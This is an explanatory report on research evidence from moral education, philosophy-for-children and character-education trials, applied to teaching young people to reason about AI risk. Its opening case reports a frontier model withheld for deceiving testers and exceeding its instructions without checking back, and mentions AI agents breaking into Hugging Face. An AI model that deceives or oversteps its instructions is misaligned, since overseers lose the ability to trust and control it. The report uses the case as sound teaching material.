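# Teaching young people to reason about AI risks: the evidence from moral education and media literacy

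## What the lessons are meant to teach and how lasting effects are measured

Education about AI risk teaches students to reason about the harm that AI systems could do and how people try to prevent it. It focuses mainly on advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or beyond the current frontier, including those that act on their own. Schools and universities face growing calls to teach it, but researchers have tested almost no such course for lasting effects. In the related fields of moral education, philosophy teaching, media literacy and engineering ethics, researchers have compared taught students with untaught ones for decades, and some retested the same students months or years later. How useful this evidence is for teaching about AI risk depends on what students should learn to do and on how researchers can tell a lasting effect from a passing one.

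### Four abilities in one decision

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had planned to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the press that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its original instructions without checking back. But the model was also expected to be a major improvement over the company's previous one, above all in handling tasks without human assistance, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. That ability adds to the danger, because a model that works alone for longer has more occasions to exceed its instructions. Should a company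 release such a model?

To answer well, a student has to notice whom the decision affects. Customers are the obvious group, but the decision also affects people who never chose to use the model and who receive its messages or have data in an app it opens without permission. It affects staff, because Jain's standard covered use inside the company, and people who would have gained from a better assistant. The student then has to weigh conflicting values, such as the model's usefulness against the risk to people who had no say in its release.

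Judging the evidence is a different ability. The public learned about the tests from the company and from a Wall Street Journal report that other outlets repeated, some in stronger words than Jain had used. A careful student would ask how often the model deceived its testers, in what kind of task, and whether anyone outside OpenAI had seen the results. Experts may still disagree about how well such tests predict a model's behaviour after release.

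The student also has to judge whether the arrangement for overseeing the company would work. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising this version after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced an arrangement under which four outside organisations evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside, with protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Questions for the student include who can overrule the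 advisory group and whether the outside organisations could publish a finding that the company disliked. In September the company held the model back, but one good outcome does not show whether the procedure would work under heavier commercial pressure.

### How researchers have tested each ability

In the 1980s, the psychologist James Rest described parts of this list when he divided moral action into four components. Moral sensitivity is noticing that a situation raises an ethical question and recognising whom it affects. Moral judgement is reasoning about which action is right and why. Moral motivation is giving that action priority over competing aims such as income or career, and moral character is the persistence to carry it out. Sensitivity and judgement correspond to the first half of the student's task, while motivation and character concern acting on a conclusion.

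Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, reviewed the tests of moral sensitivity and found that researchers had focused mostly on moral judgement, partly because reliable tests of it already existed. Yet judgement accounts for only about 10 to 15% of the variation between people in moral behaviour. Jordan opens with the example of Ford's Pinto, a small 1970s car that could burst into flames when hit from behind at more than 30 miles an hour. A recall coordinator at Ford saw the evidence, including photographs of a burnt car in which several people had died, and voted against a recall. He later wrote that his concern for human life had faded while he worked there.

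Tests of ethical sensitivity therefore don't tell participants what the ethical issue is. In the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test, one of the oldest, dental students observe an exchange with a patient, take the dentist's role and explain what they would recommend. Raters then score whether the student noticed, for instance, how the patient's means compared with the likely benefit of the treatment. Third-year students outscored first-years, which Jordan interprets as a sign that sensitivity depends on knowledge of the field. People outside the professions may notice few ethical issues. In one study that Jordan reviews, viewers of a television report on a hit-and-run accident named on average 3.6 of 11 ethical issues and 1.7 of the 6 parties with a stake in them. If a teacher opens a lesson by asking whether a company should release a deceptive model, students don't have to notice the ethical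 issue themselves.

The standard measure of moral judgement is the Defining Issues Test. Test-takers read short dilemmas (five in the *DIT2* version; Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999), such as whether a reporter should publish a damaging story about a political candidate, then rate and rank a list of considerations by importance. They score higher the more weight they give to fair procedures and basic rights over personal advantage or existing rules.

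The Defining Issues Test is reliable, and judgement has the longest record of any ability discussed here because moral education trials, especially those of dilemma discussion, have used the test. It has two drawbacks for a course on AI risk. Takers choose from a list of considerations, so a high score does not show that they could have thought of them unaided. Scores also correlate with political attitudes, typically at 0.40 to 0.65 according to *About the DIT*, published by the University of Alabama, whose centre runs the test. The centre maintains that the test measures something beyond politics. Bebeau's *The defining issues test and the four component model* found that most studies of ethics teaching in professional schools measure only judgement, even though those schools have the best tests of sensitivity.

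Media literacy, the ability to judge the reliability of information and its sources, has its own research tradition, which includes some very large trials, one of them across 583 villages in Bihar, India. The main outcome is discernment, which is how much more a person believes or shares true items than false ones. Researchers need the comparison because a lesson can make students doubt everything, which lowers belief in true items along with false ones and does not improve discernment. The measure fits only part of reasoning about AI risk. Researchers can check a claim that a company cancelled a model, but they cannot yet check a forecast of what such models will do in five years.

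Researchers have tested judgement of oversight arrangements least of all. The closest field is civic education, but its trials mostly measure other outcomes. Donbavand, Hoskins and Parton (2021), in *Citizenship Education for Political Engagement*, found 25 controlled trials that measured political engagement. A research brief from UNU-WIDER, the United Nations University's institute for development economics, reports that civic education programmes produce fairly long-lasting gains in political information and participation but have much less influence on tolerance and trust. Voting more often and knowing more about parliament don't necessarily make a young person better at judging whether a safety committee could stop a release.

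Work on AI itself has only begun to fill the gap. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) deals with how software engineering students check and correct what AI tools produce. This is narrower than overseeing a company, but the paper's advice on assessment still applies. It recommends that teachers have students record what made them intervene and why, because a finished product reveals little about whether the student checked it. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) proposes a university curriculum in which students anticipate failures and justify choices on realistic cases. Its first recommendation is to build evidence by rigorously assessing what students learn.

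### Measuring an effect

Trials in all these traditions report an effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of taught and untaught students divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. If untaught students average 60 points on a test with an SD of 10 and taught students average 63, the effect is 0.30 SD. That would move a student from the middle of the untaught group to about its 62nd percentile.

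The untaught group matters because students improve anyway. The University of Alabama's centre cites a dozen studies in which scores on the Defining Issues Test rose by 0.80 SD between the first and last years of college. For dilemma discussion, in which groups of students argue about a case where values conflict, it reports an average gain of 0.40 SD, against 0.09 in comparison groups. A lecturer who tested students only at the start and end of a degree would attribute much of this ordinary growth to the ethics course.

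Randomly assigning individual pupils is often impractical, since classmates share a teacher and talk to one another. Many researchers instead run a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole schools, classes or villages to the teaching or to a comparison group. This makes the results less precise, because twenty pupils from one class resemble each other and so provide less information than twenty pupils from twenty schools. Researchers who ignore this resemblance in their analysis are more likely to mistake chance differences for effects.

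To find out whether a course has a lasting effect, researchers need a delayed test, which students take months or years after the teaching ends. If an effect of 0.30 SD at the end of the course has fallen to 0.10 SD by then, the persistence rate is 33% and fadeout is 67%. Both terms describe the skill as it was taught, while transfer means using that skill on a subject the course didn't cover. A student who could examine a chatbot company's release decision in May but not the following January shows fadeout. If the student can still do this in January but can't apply the same questions to a maker of self-driving lorries, that is a failure of transfer. A course on AI risk needs to produce both lasting skill and transfer, because the models in the lessons will be obsolete before most students have any say over later ones.

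### How much of an effect survives

The broadest evidence on fadeout comes from *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025). It draws on the studies in eight earlier reviews, on subjects from phonics to the prevention of drug use, and includes only randomised trials that followed the same participants for at least six months after the programme ended. Of the 305 studies examined, 109 were excluded because they were not randomised and another 89 because they lacked a long enough follow-up. The main analysis covers 87 trials, with participants who were between 0 and 14 years old at the start.

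The average effect was 0.30 SD at the end of teaching, 0.21 six to twelve months later, and 0.07 at one to two years. The last figure is the least certain, because it rests on far fewer measurements and the studies that kept testing longest had begun with larger effects. An alternative statistical model gave a similar decline, from 0.26 to 0.15 to 0.09. Watts and colleagues also found that only 37 (19%) of the 199 effects above 0.20 SD at the end of teaching had not shrunk after a year, and they found no pattern linking those 37.

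From the tests at six to twelve months they derived a forecasting rule:

delayed effect = 0.46 × end-of-teaching effect + 0.06

For an effect of 0.30 SD the rule gives 0.138 + 0.06, or about 0.20. The constant of 0.06 makes more difference to small effects than to large ones:

| Effect at end of teaching (SD) | Forecast after 6 to 12 months (SD) | Share still present |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.13 | 86% |
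| 0.30 | 0.20 | 66% |
| 0.60 | 0.34 | 56% |

A course with a small initial effect can therefore have a high persistence rate even if nothing about the course makes its effects last. When the initial effect is below about 0.11 SD, the formula even predicts growth, which is not a sound basis for planning. Watts and colleagues suggest that the formula's constant may reflect benefits that the test at the end of teaching missed, or errors specific to individual studies. If it reflects such errors, it may not reappear when the programme is repeated elsewhere.

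Watts and colleagues compared twelve programme features to see which predicted lasting effects, and found that together they explained little of the variation in persistence. Programmes of seven months or more kept no larger a share of their effect than shorter ones. Programmes with a narrow aim did better than broad ones, and those for children over seven did better than those for younger children, but neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. At one to two years of follow-up, the age difference was in the opposite direction.

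Lessons on AI risk are meant to help students judge new cases years later, so they fail in their purpose if the skill has faded by then. Some educators think the worry about fadeout is overblown. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) give this view to an imaginary sceptic, who compares a finished education programme with a weight-loss exercise programme that has ended. The comparison has some merit, though less for lessons on AI risk. Watts and colleagues themselves warn against giving up on programmes whose effects fade, since a few have produced later benefits after the gains in measured skills had disappeared.

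The forecasting rule is also limited by the age of the participants, who were on average just under eight when their programmes began. The outcomes were mostly measures such as reading, mathematics, behaviour and substance use. Critical thinking appears only among eleven outcomes that Watts and colleagues could not place in their main categories. For a 17-year-old arguing about whether a company should release a model, a forecast of 0.20 SD is a reasonable assumption for planning a trial, but results from delayed tests on older teenagers and adults should replace it wherever they exist.

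## Classroom discussion of moral dilemmas

Dilemma discussion has one of the longest records of testing in moral education. Many of the students in its trials were teenagers or adults, unlike the young children on whom Watts and colleagues based their forecasting rule. Researchers know fairly well how a few weeks of discussion affect students' reasoning, but much less about how much of that effect remains a year later or whether students act differently.

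### Kohlberg's stages and Blatt's classes

The method grew out of the work of Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who told children and adolescents short stories about moral conflicts and asked what the main character should do. In the best-known story, a man called Heinz has a wife who is dying. The druggist who discovered the medicine that might save her charges twice the $1,000 or so that Heinz can raise, and refuses to sell it for less or let him pay later. Heinz breaks into the shop and steals it. According to course notes from Prince Sultan University, Kohlberg was interested in the reasoning behind people's answers, not whether they approved of the theft, and he sorted that reasoning into six stages.

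| Stage | What makes an action right | A typical reason about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying authority and avoiding punishment | He shouldn't steal, because the police will catch him |
| 2 | Serving one's own interests, with fair exchange | He should, because he needs his wife and she would do it for him |
| 3 | Being a good person in the eyes of others | He should, because a good husband would |
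| 4 | Keeping the law and the social order | He shouldn't, because nobody could rely on laws that desperate people may break |
| 5 | Respecting basic rights and fair agreements | He should, because the right to life comes before the right to property |
| 6 | Following principles that hold for everyone | He should, and he should do the same for a stranger |

Kohlberg held that people go through these stages in the same order, though many adults never reach the last two. He first linked the theory to teaching in schools in 1966, according to *Synthesis of Research in Search of Effective Character Education*, an early-1990s survey for ASCD, an American association of educators.

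Moshe Blatt, a doctoral student of Lawrence Kohlberg, tested whether discussing moral dilemmas in class could move students up Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning. He expected that students who heard reasons one stage above their own would notice that their own reasons fell short and would advance. He first held weekly discussions with a Sunday-school class of 11- and 12-year-olds for about three months, and most of them advanced by roughly a stage. In a second experiment, in ordinary schools, the gains were smaller, but the taught students were still ahead of the comparison students a year later. Few later experimenters waited that long before retesting. Because Blatt had a stake in the idea and led the Sunday-school class himself, his results left open whether other teachers could repeat them.

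### A discussion from start to finish

Suppose a teacher reads the Heinz story aloud to a class of 15-year-olds and checks that everyone has the facts right, including what Heinz tried before he broke in. Each student then writes down whether Heinz should have stolen the drug and why, before hearing anyone else's opinion. One girl writes that he should have, because a good husband would do anything for his wife.

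The students compare their reasons in groups of five or six. A classmate asks the girl whether Heinz should also steal for a stranger, and she has no answer, since her reason only covers husbands. Another student objects that shops would close if anyone in need could rob them. Someone else replies that people have property laws so that they can live together safely, so it would be strange to let a person die to uphold one of those laws. The teacher asks for the reason behind each answer without saying who is right. When the group passes over a more developed argument, the teacher repeats it and asks what the others think.

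At the end, everyone writes down their answer and reasons again. The girl may still approve of the theft, but now because she thinks a stranger would have the same right to life. Or she may have changed her mind because of the argument about shops. Kohlberg would have counted either as progress, because her new reason applies to more people than her old one did.

The most disputed step is having students hear more developed reasons. Handbooks for teachers turned Blatt's expectation into a rule that someone must argue exactly one stage above the class. Berkowitz reviewed the experiments behind the rule in *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion* (1981) and found little support for it. In the first experiment, from 1966, participants who heard reasons one stage above their own barely advanced, and they did better than the comparison group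 only because that group regressed. In an experiment by the psychologist Charles Keasey, such participants improved more than others when tested after a day, but two weeks later their advantage had gone.

Both experimenters had exposed people to the arguments only once, which is unlikely to produce a lasting change. Berkowitz and two colleagues instead had pairs of undergraduates discuss dilemmas five times over about two months, with no teacher present. The students who gained most had a partner about a third of a stage ahead. For example, one student might reason entirely at stage 3, which is about being a good person, while their partner mostly does the same but draws at least a fifth of their reasons from stage 4, which is about law and order. Partners who were further ahead helped less.

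A class with ordinary differences between students therefore already has most of what the method requires. Few teachers could follow the stricter rule anyway. Berkowitz, who had scored more than a thousand interviews for moral stage, thought it impractical to expect teachers to learn to score them.

Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues (1977), in *Secondary School Moral Discussion Programmes Led by Social Studies Teachers*, observed regular classroom teachers over a school year and found that students advanced substantially in some classes and hardly at all in others. The number of discussions a class held was one of three factors associated with a gain.

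Leading such a discussion is hard even with a script. Primary Ethics, a charity in the Australian state of New South Wales, trains volunteers to teach ethics in primary schools and gives them a story and questions to read out in each lesson. For the charity's *Passion and commitment in action*, staff observed 81 lessons in late 2022 and judged that the class reasoned together at least satisfactorily in about 73% of them. But 66% of the volunteers gave children no time to think after a question, and 65% did not encourage them to connect one idea with another. The charity was reviewing its own work, and it did not test the children's reasoning, so the figures don't measure learning. They do suggest which parts of the method people with little training drop first.

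### What the reviews found

ASCD lists five reviews of dilemma discussion from the 1980s that reached much the same result. In about 80% of the studies that lasted a semester, students moved up by an average of a quarter to half a stage, and usually by less than a third. All the movement was between stages 2 and 4. A student who gains a third of a stage still argues mostly as she did before, but brings in a wider consideration somewhat more often.

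*Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma, 1985), still the best-known review of dilemma discussion, combined 55 studies that used the Defining Issues Test. Participants ranged from junior high school pupils to adults, and programmes lasted from a few hours to a year. Dilemma discussion produced a modest average effect, as did programmes of psychological development, in which students reflect on themselves, often alongside a practical activity such as counselling other students. The review does not list the third main type, courses in social studies and the humanities, among the successes. Programmes of about 3 to 12 weeks did best. Every age group gained, but participants aged 24 and over gained more than younger ones.

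In the University of Alabama's figures, the modest effect of dilemma discussion is about 0.31 SD after subtracting the comparison groups' gain. If the forecasting rule for young children held for these older students, about 0.20 SD would remain after six to twelve months. That number is a guess, because none of the review's main findings concerns delayed tests.

The result about length also needs some care, because nobody randomly assigned classes to short or long programmes. The long ones may have differed in other ways, such as by spreading the same few discussions over more weeks. However, Watts and colleagues also found no advantage for longer programmes among young children. A school that has room for eight good discussions in a term probably loses little by not running a full-year programme.

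A flaw in the Defining Issues Test would affect all 55 studies, and one possible flaw that critics have identified is political bias. The test's scores correlate with political attitudes, and its design may be part of the reason. According to the University of Alabama, James Rest, who created the test, set the top of the scale using the scores of professionals in political science and philosophy. One index calculated from the test, called Humanitarian/Liberalism, counts how often a person makes the same choices as that group. A conservative student who reasons well might therefore score lower than a liberal one who reasons no better. Rest's group replied in the late 1990s that scores still helped to predict people's views and behaviour after researchers controlled for political attitudes.

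The objection is weaker for a randomised trial, because the groups have a similar mix of liberal and conservative students. But a course could still raise scores by making its students more liberal. This matters for AI risk, where opinions about regulating companies already partly follow party lines. Researchers could check for this by asking students about their political attitudes before and after the course.

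Verbal ability is the other possible explanation. Students with a large vocabulary may pick the considerations that sound most impressive. Berkowitz cites an experiment in which people preferred lower-stage arguments to higher ones when the lower ones had more elaborate wording. Rest anticipated this and put a few grand-sounding but meaningless statements into the test, so that researchers could identify people who ranked them highly and discard their answers. Ten weeks of talking about Heinz also seems unlikely to noticeably improve anyone's general verbal ability. Verbal ability therefore explains differences between students better than it explains a difference between a taught group and a randomly chosen untaught one. The course might still teach the vocabulary of rights and fairness without the reasoning. A test that requires students to produce their own arguments would make this easier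 to detect.

The newest review, described by Noetel and Basarkod (2026) in *Research shows ethics education teaches kids right from wrong*, is broader. They and their colleagues combined 92 randomised trials from 20 countries and nearly five decades, with 12,693 students from primary school to university. In 54 of the trials the comparison group had no ethics lessons, and the other 38 compared one kind of ethics teaching with another. Students who were taught ethics were better at noticing ethical issues, gave better reasons and more often wanted to put doing the right thing first. About four in five trials showed meaningful gains.

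Random assignment and the wider range of outcomes make this stronger evidence than the 1985 review, above all for moral sensitivity, which the Defining Issues Test does not measure. But the average trial had only about 138 students, and researchers are least likely to publish small trials with disappointing results. A count of successful trials is also a poor guide to how much students gained. Noetel and Basarkod do not report the average gain in SD or how long the gains lasted, and they did not measure students' long-term behaviour.

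Their other main finding was that programmes that relied on discussion worked well, while those with only lectures and readings did not. A statement from Basarkod's university, carried by CathNews, makes a weaker claim, that lectures and readings alone lacked "clear evidence of effectiveness". That could mean that lectures fail, or that too few trials have tested them. Discussion is not always the best method, since a review of research ethics training for scientists found intellectual deliberation less effective than other approaches. For school and university students in general, discussion is still probably the better choice.

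### Do better reasons change what people do?

Most people who want schools to teach ethics hope that students will behave better. ASCD reports that none of the dilemma discussion studies in the earlier reviews had measured behaviour, and that other research had found only weak links between moral stage and conduct. One study of fourth- and eighth-graders found more conduct problems at stage 2, where children reason from their own interests, than at stage 1, where they reason from obedience, or at stage 3. Moving a class from stage 1 to stage 2 would therefore count as progress on Kohlberg's scale but might make behaviour worse. Noetel and Basarkod point out that people who reason better tend to help others more and commit fewer offences as adolescents. These are associations, and something else, such as a stable home, could explain both the reasoning and the conduct.

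Kohlberg came to think that discussion was not enough. In the late 1970s he turned to the "just community", a small school in which students and staff debated real problems and agreed on rules that they enforced together. In one such school in Massachusetts, students changed their behaviour over race relations, stealing and absence. They never agreed on a rule about drugs, because they did not share their teachers' view that the school needed one. There was no comparison group and a good deal of peer pressure, so the example is weak evidence about reasoning. But it is one of the few cases in which students practised overseeing an institution as well as talking about it.

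A deeper objection is that reasoning may not be what moves people. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that people judge mostly by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. The behavior of professional ethicists seems to support this. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel compared them with other professors on matters from charitable giving to answering students' emails and found that they behaved no better.

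In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether studying the ethics of eating meat changed how much meat students bought. The study covered 1,332 students in four large introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week in 2017, some discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat, while the rest studied the ethics of giving to charity as a comparison. The meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating factory-farmed meat, argued about it for 50 minutes and could watch an 11-minute film at home. Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, the best-known philosophical advocate of vegetarianism, predicted that these students would buy less meat. Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable difference.

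About a week later, 43% of the students in the meat groups agreed in an anonymous questionnaire that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, against 29% in the charity groups. On the full agreement scale, the difference was 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, who did not know anyone would look at the receipts. Among purchases of $4.99 or more, the cut-off for something like a meal, the share with meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. The drop came from many students eating a little less meat, and hardly anyone became a vegetarian.

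Schwitzgebel was wrong about how his own experiment would turn out, but the experiment has weaknesses. He and his colleagues could not fully randomise the groups because the teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who chose the topic of meat were vegetarians. A second measure showed no difference between the groups. The researchers sent every student a $10 voucher for one campus restaurant. Only a third of the students used it, and 10% of those in each group chose something without meat.

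*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a 2019 repeat of the experiment with 730 students, most of whom had non-vegetarian teaching assistants. This time the comparison group was students outside the three courses. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases among the taught students and stayed the same in the comparison group. Half the discussion groups watched the film in class, which made no difference to students' opinions. Students who only read and argued, without seeing the film, also bought less meat, though the drop was smaller and barely statistically significant.

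In the first experiment, the researchers saw no sign that the effect faded, but their receipts covered only a few weeks for most students, and they put the duration at "at least several weeks". They had hoped to follow the second group for a year or more, but the pandemic closed the restaurants. Longer records come from economists who taught students at another Californian college about meat, climate and health. In their first study, which Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarise, meat fell from about 58% to 54% of the taught students' meals and was back near its old level by the end of the academic year. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a later study by the same group, a drop of 5.6 percentage points held for three years. The later result deserves more weight because the first study had only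 215 students and its two groups already differed before the lesson. The later study also has the longest follow-up of behaviour in this line of research.

Other attempts did not change behaviour. In *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) ran three randomised experiments with a 20-minute film. Viewers said that they intended to eat less meat, in some cases much less, but then ate as before. Researchers who only ask students what they plan to do can therefore be badly misled.

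In Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, Cokelet answers the intuition objection by citing the Riverside result as evidence that reason can be "in the driver's seat for some people". He may be right, but the experiment does not separate the effect of reasoning from other influences. Students might have felt disgust, or noticed that people they liked avoided meat. Those who called factory-farmed meat unethical were only slightly less likely to buy it (a correlation of −0.13), which is odd if a change of belief was the main cause of the result. Haidt's own theory may offer a better reply. It holds that people seldom argue themselves out of an intuition, but that other people's arguments can shift it. If so, group discussion is a more promising setting for moral reasoning than studying a textbook alone.

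The meat lessons also differed from a dilemma discussion in that the only assigned reading argued for one side, although students heard objections in class. The researchers chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that eating less factory-farmed meat is better, so they could treat fewer meat purchases as a success. This is close to directive teaching, which aims to bring students to a particular conclusion. It can also misfire. After reading an article by Singer against spending on luxuries, students in the charity groups were less inclined to give up luxuries than the students who had studied meat. Experts do not similarly agree on when a company should release a powerful AI model, so a course that moved every student towards the same answer would change their opinions without necessarily improving their judgement.

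## Philosophy and character programmes tested across many schools

Most trials of dilemma discussion covered a handful of classes. If a school system adopted a course on AI risk, ordinary teachers in hundreds of schools would have to teach it, and researchers have tested few programmes that teach reasoning or values on that scale. One exception is Philosophy for Children, in which pupils discuss questions such as what makes something fair. Two large trials of it in England had different results, and neither measured the outcomes most philosophers would hope to see.

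### A philosophy session and its early record

Matthew Lipman, an American professor, developed Philosophy for Children in New Jersey in 1970. In Britain, the non-profit society SAPERE trains teachers to use it. *Philosophy for Children* (Gorard, Siddiqui and See, 2015) lists ten stages in a session, which teachers may spread over more than one lesson.

A class of nine-year-olds might sit in a circle while the teacher reads a story about a boy who keeps a secret that harms his friend. The children think in silence for a minute, then talk in pairs. Small groups each write a question that calls for a reasoned judgement, and the class votes to discuss one, perhaps whether it is ever right to break a promise. Every child who gives an opinion must also give a reason. The teacher asks whether a claim holds for all promises or only some, invites counterexamples and shows that a good argument would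 change her mind. At the end, each child sums up their view without anyone contradicting it, and the class reviews how well the discussion went.

Here the children have to find the question in the story, whereas in a dilemma discussion the teacher sets it. They may therefore get some practice in moral sensitivity as well as moral judgement.

Early studies were small but reported very good results. Lipman taught 20 pupils for nine weeks and compared them with 20 who had social studies lessons. He reported gains in reasoning and reading, and the reading gain was still present two and a half years later. A later review of small studies put the average effect at 0.43 SD, but some of those studies used a reasoning test that Lipman's institute had commissioned to match its own curriculum, which favoured the taught pupils. A study in Dundee used a general reasoning test and found a gain of 0.7 SD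 after 16 months of weekly lessons. Two years later the taught pupils were still ahead, apart from the lowest achievers. But the study had complete results for only 115 of 177 pupils, who came from eight classes, so a couple of unusually good teachers could have produced much of the gain.

### The 2015 trial and its critics

The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in English schools, paid for a much larger test. Gorard and colleagues, who were independent of SAPERE, randomly assigned 22 of 48 volunteer primary schools to start the programme in early 2013 and the other 26 to wait. The schools had above-average numbers of poor pupils. Teachers received two days of training and further support in school, and most held one session a week, usually in place of a literacy lesson.

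The trial included 3,159 pupils aged about eight to ten, all due to take a reasoning test before and after the programme. The reading and maths results cover only the 1,529 pupils in the older year group. The evaluators compared these pupils' national test scores at about age seven with their scores at eleven. The philosophy pupils improved by 0.12 SD more in reading and 0.10 SD more in maths than the comparison group, which the evaluators translated into about two months of extra progress. Gains in writing were about the same in both groups. Newspapers were enthusiastic, and one reported that philosophy was the best way to improve children's maths.

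Critics soon pointed out that the report had no test of statistical significance, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. Gorard and colleagues wrote that the reading and maths results were unlikely to be due to chance but gave no calculation. The omission mattered because they had randomised only 48 schools, not individual pupils. Camden's *EEF defends philosophy report* quotes the reply of the foundation's evaluation manager, Camilla Nevill, that evaluators use a variety of statistical approaches and that the foundation had rated the evidence only moderately secure, at three out of five. The teacher Andrew Old asked what a study would have to look like to score below three.

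The mathematics education researcher Matthew Inglis raised a more serious problem. The philosophy schools had started behind, as the average scores show (in SD above or below the average for all pupils in the trial):

| Subject | Philosophy pupils, age 7 | Philosophy pupils, age 11 | Comparison pupils, age 7 | Comparison pupils, age 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −0.08 | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
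| Maths | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.08 | +0.04 |

The philosophy pupils were therefore still slightly behind at eleven, and the published effect is entirely a narrowing of that gap. Inglis (2015), in *Does teaching philosophy to children improve their reading, writing and mathematics achievement?*, argued that such a gap narrows without any help, because a group that scores low partly by bad luck tends to score closer to the average next time (regression to the mean). Inglis concluded that the trial's results were what we would expect if the lessons did nothing.

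In the report's data, the spread of pupils' reading gains implies a correlation of about 0.6 between scores at seven and at eleven, so a starting gap of 0.16 SD would shrink to about 0.10 SD without the philosophy lessons. The actual gap at eleven was 0.04 SD, which leaves about 0.06 SD for the lessons, half the published figure. The same calculation gives about 0.04 SD for maths. These estimates are approximate because they treat differences between schools like differences between pupils, but effects this small in 48 schools cannot be distinguished from zero.

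The results for poorer pupils support the same conclusion. Their reading gain of 0.29 SD was the largest in the report, but they had started 0.30 SD behind poorer pupils in the comparison schools. They made no gain on the reasoning test, which is arguably closer to what philosophy lessons teach.

### The larger trial

The Education Endowment Foundation decided to test the programme again, at a cost of £1.2 million (Schools Week, *EEF hands out £1m for second pilot of controversial philosophy programme*). *Evaluation of philosophy for children* (Lord, Dirie and colleagues, 2021) compared 75 schools that adopted the programme with 123 that did not. The main outcome was reading at the end of primary school among pupils eligible for free school meals, the usual English measure of poverty. These pupils made no additional progress in reading, and the year group as a whole made none in reading or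 maths. The foundation gave this result its highest security rating, five out of five, and has no plans for a further trial.

These results don't rule out that the lessons improve reasoning. The evaluators measured social and communication skills by asking pupils to respond to only two statements about themselves, one on how well they explained their ideas and the other on whether they could work with people who disagreed with them. Pupils who had the lessons answered much like those who hadn't. The foundation suggested that single items may be unable to capture such complex skills. Self-ratings can also fall as skills improve, because a girl who has spent two years hearing classmates point out flaws in her explanations may explain better but feel less confident about explaining. Neither statement concerns whether an action is right. To learn about moral reasoning, the evaluators would have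 had to give pupils an unfamiliar case and ask whom it affected, what should happen and why.

Teachers were far more positive. In the programme schools, 96% felt that pupils had become more respectful of others' opinions, and 93% felt that pupils expressed their views more clearly. They thought the sessions were especially good for children who lacked confidence. Their views are some evidence, because teachers hear things in a discussion that a questionnaire misses. But they had also put two years into the programme, and they had no untaught class for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much the children would have improved anyway.

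Two other studies come a little closer to the skills themselves. In *Non-cognitive impacts of philosophy for children*, a study for the Nuffield Foundation, Gorard's team gave questionnaires on matters such as confidence and engagement with other opinions to more than 1,000 philosophy pupils and over 1,600 others. The philosophy pupils did slightly better. However, the comparison pupils came from a trial of a different programme, and differences in background and starting scores may explain most of the advantage.

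The other study is from the Philosophy Foundation, a British organisation that teaches philosophy in schools. Emma Worley described it in a comment on Daily Nous' *Philosophy for Kids Is not Math for Kids or Reading for Kids*. Over 12 weeks, the count of successful reasoning moves rose from 20.75 to 26.25 in classes that held philosophical discussions, and from 24 to 39.25 in classes where the teacher also taught critical thinking explicitly. The study was small, had no untaught group or delayed test, and was run by an organisation that wanted to improve its own teaching. But it is the only one of these studies that counted reasoning moves as pupils made them, and it suggests that teachers shouldn't rely on discussion alone to teach pupils what a good argument needs.

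The larger trial took place in ordinary schools, and after two years 35 of the 75 were not delivering the programme at the expected level. Six had not delivered it at all because priorities had changed or senior staff had left. However, the schools that made time for weekly philosophy did not fall behind in reading or maths.

### Seven character programmes in American schools

A large American trial reached a similar result. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, tested seven programmes meant to improve social skills and character in primary schools. *Study Finds Few Benefits in Character Education* (Sparks, 2010) lists all seven, including Positive Action, Second Step and PATHS (Promoting Alternative Thinking Strategies). Researchers randomly assigned 84 schools to use one of the programmes or carry on as usual, then followed one cohort of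 pupils from the start of third grade in 2004 to the end of fifth grade in 2007, when they were about eleven.

*Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (Ruby and Doolittle, 2010) reports the combined effect of seven programmes on 20 measures of behaviour, academic performance, social and emotional development, and school climate in each of three years. Two of the 60 estimates were statistically significant, and about three would be expected by chance if none of the programmes worked. For the programmes taken separately, 16 of 420 estimates were significant, against 21 expected by chance, and seven of the 16 were harmful effects. Among pupils who began with different levels of risk, there were more significant differences than chance would produce, but the evaluators concluded overall that the programmes had not improved outcomes for particular groups either.

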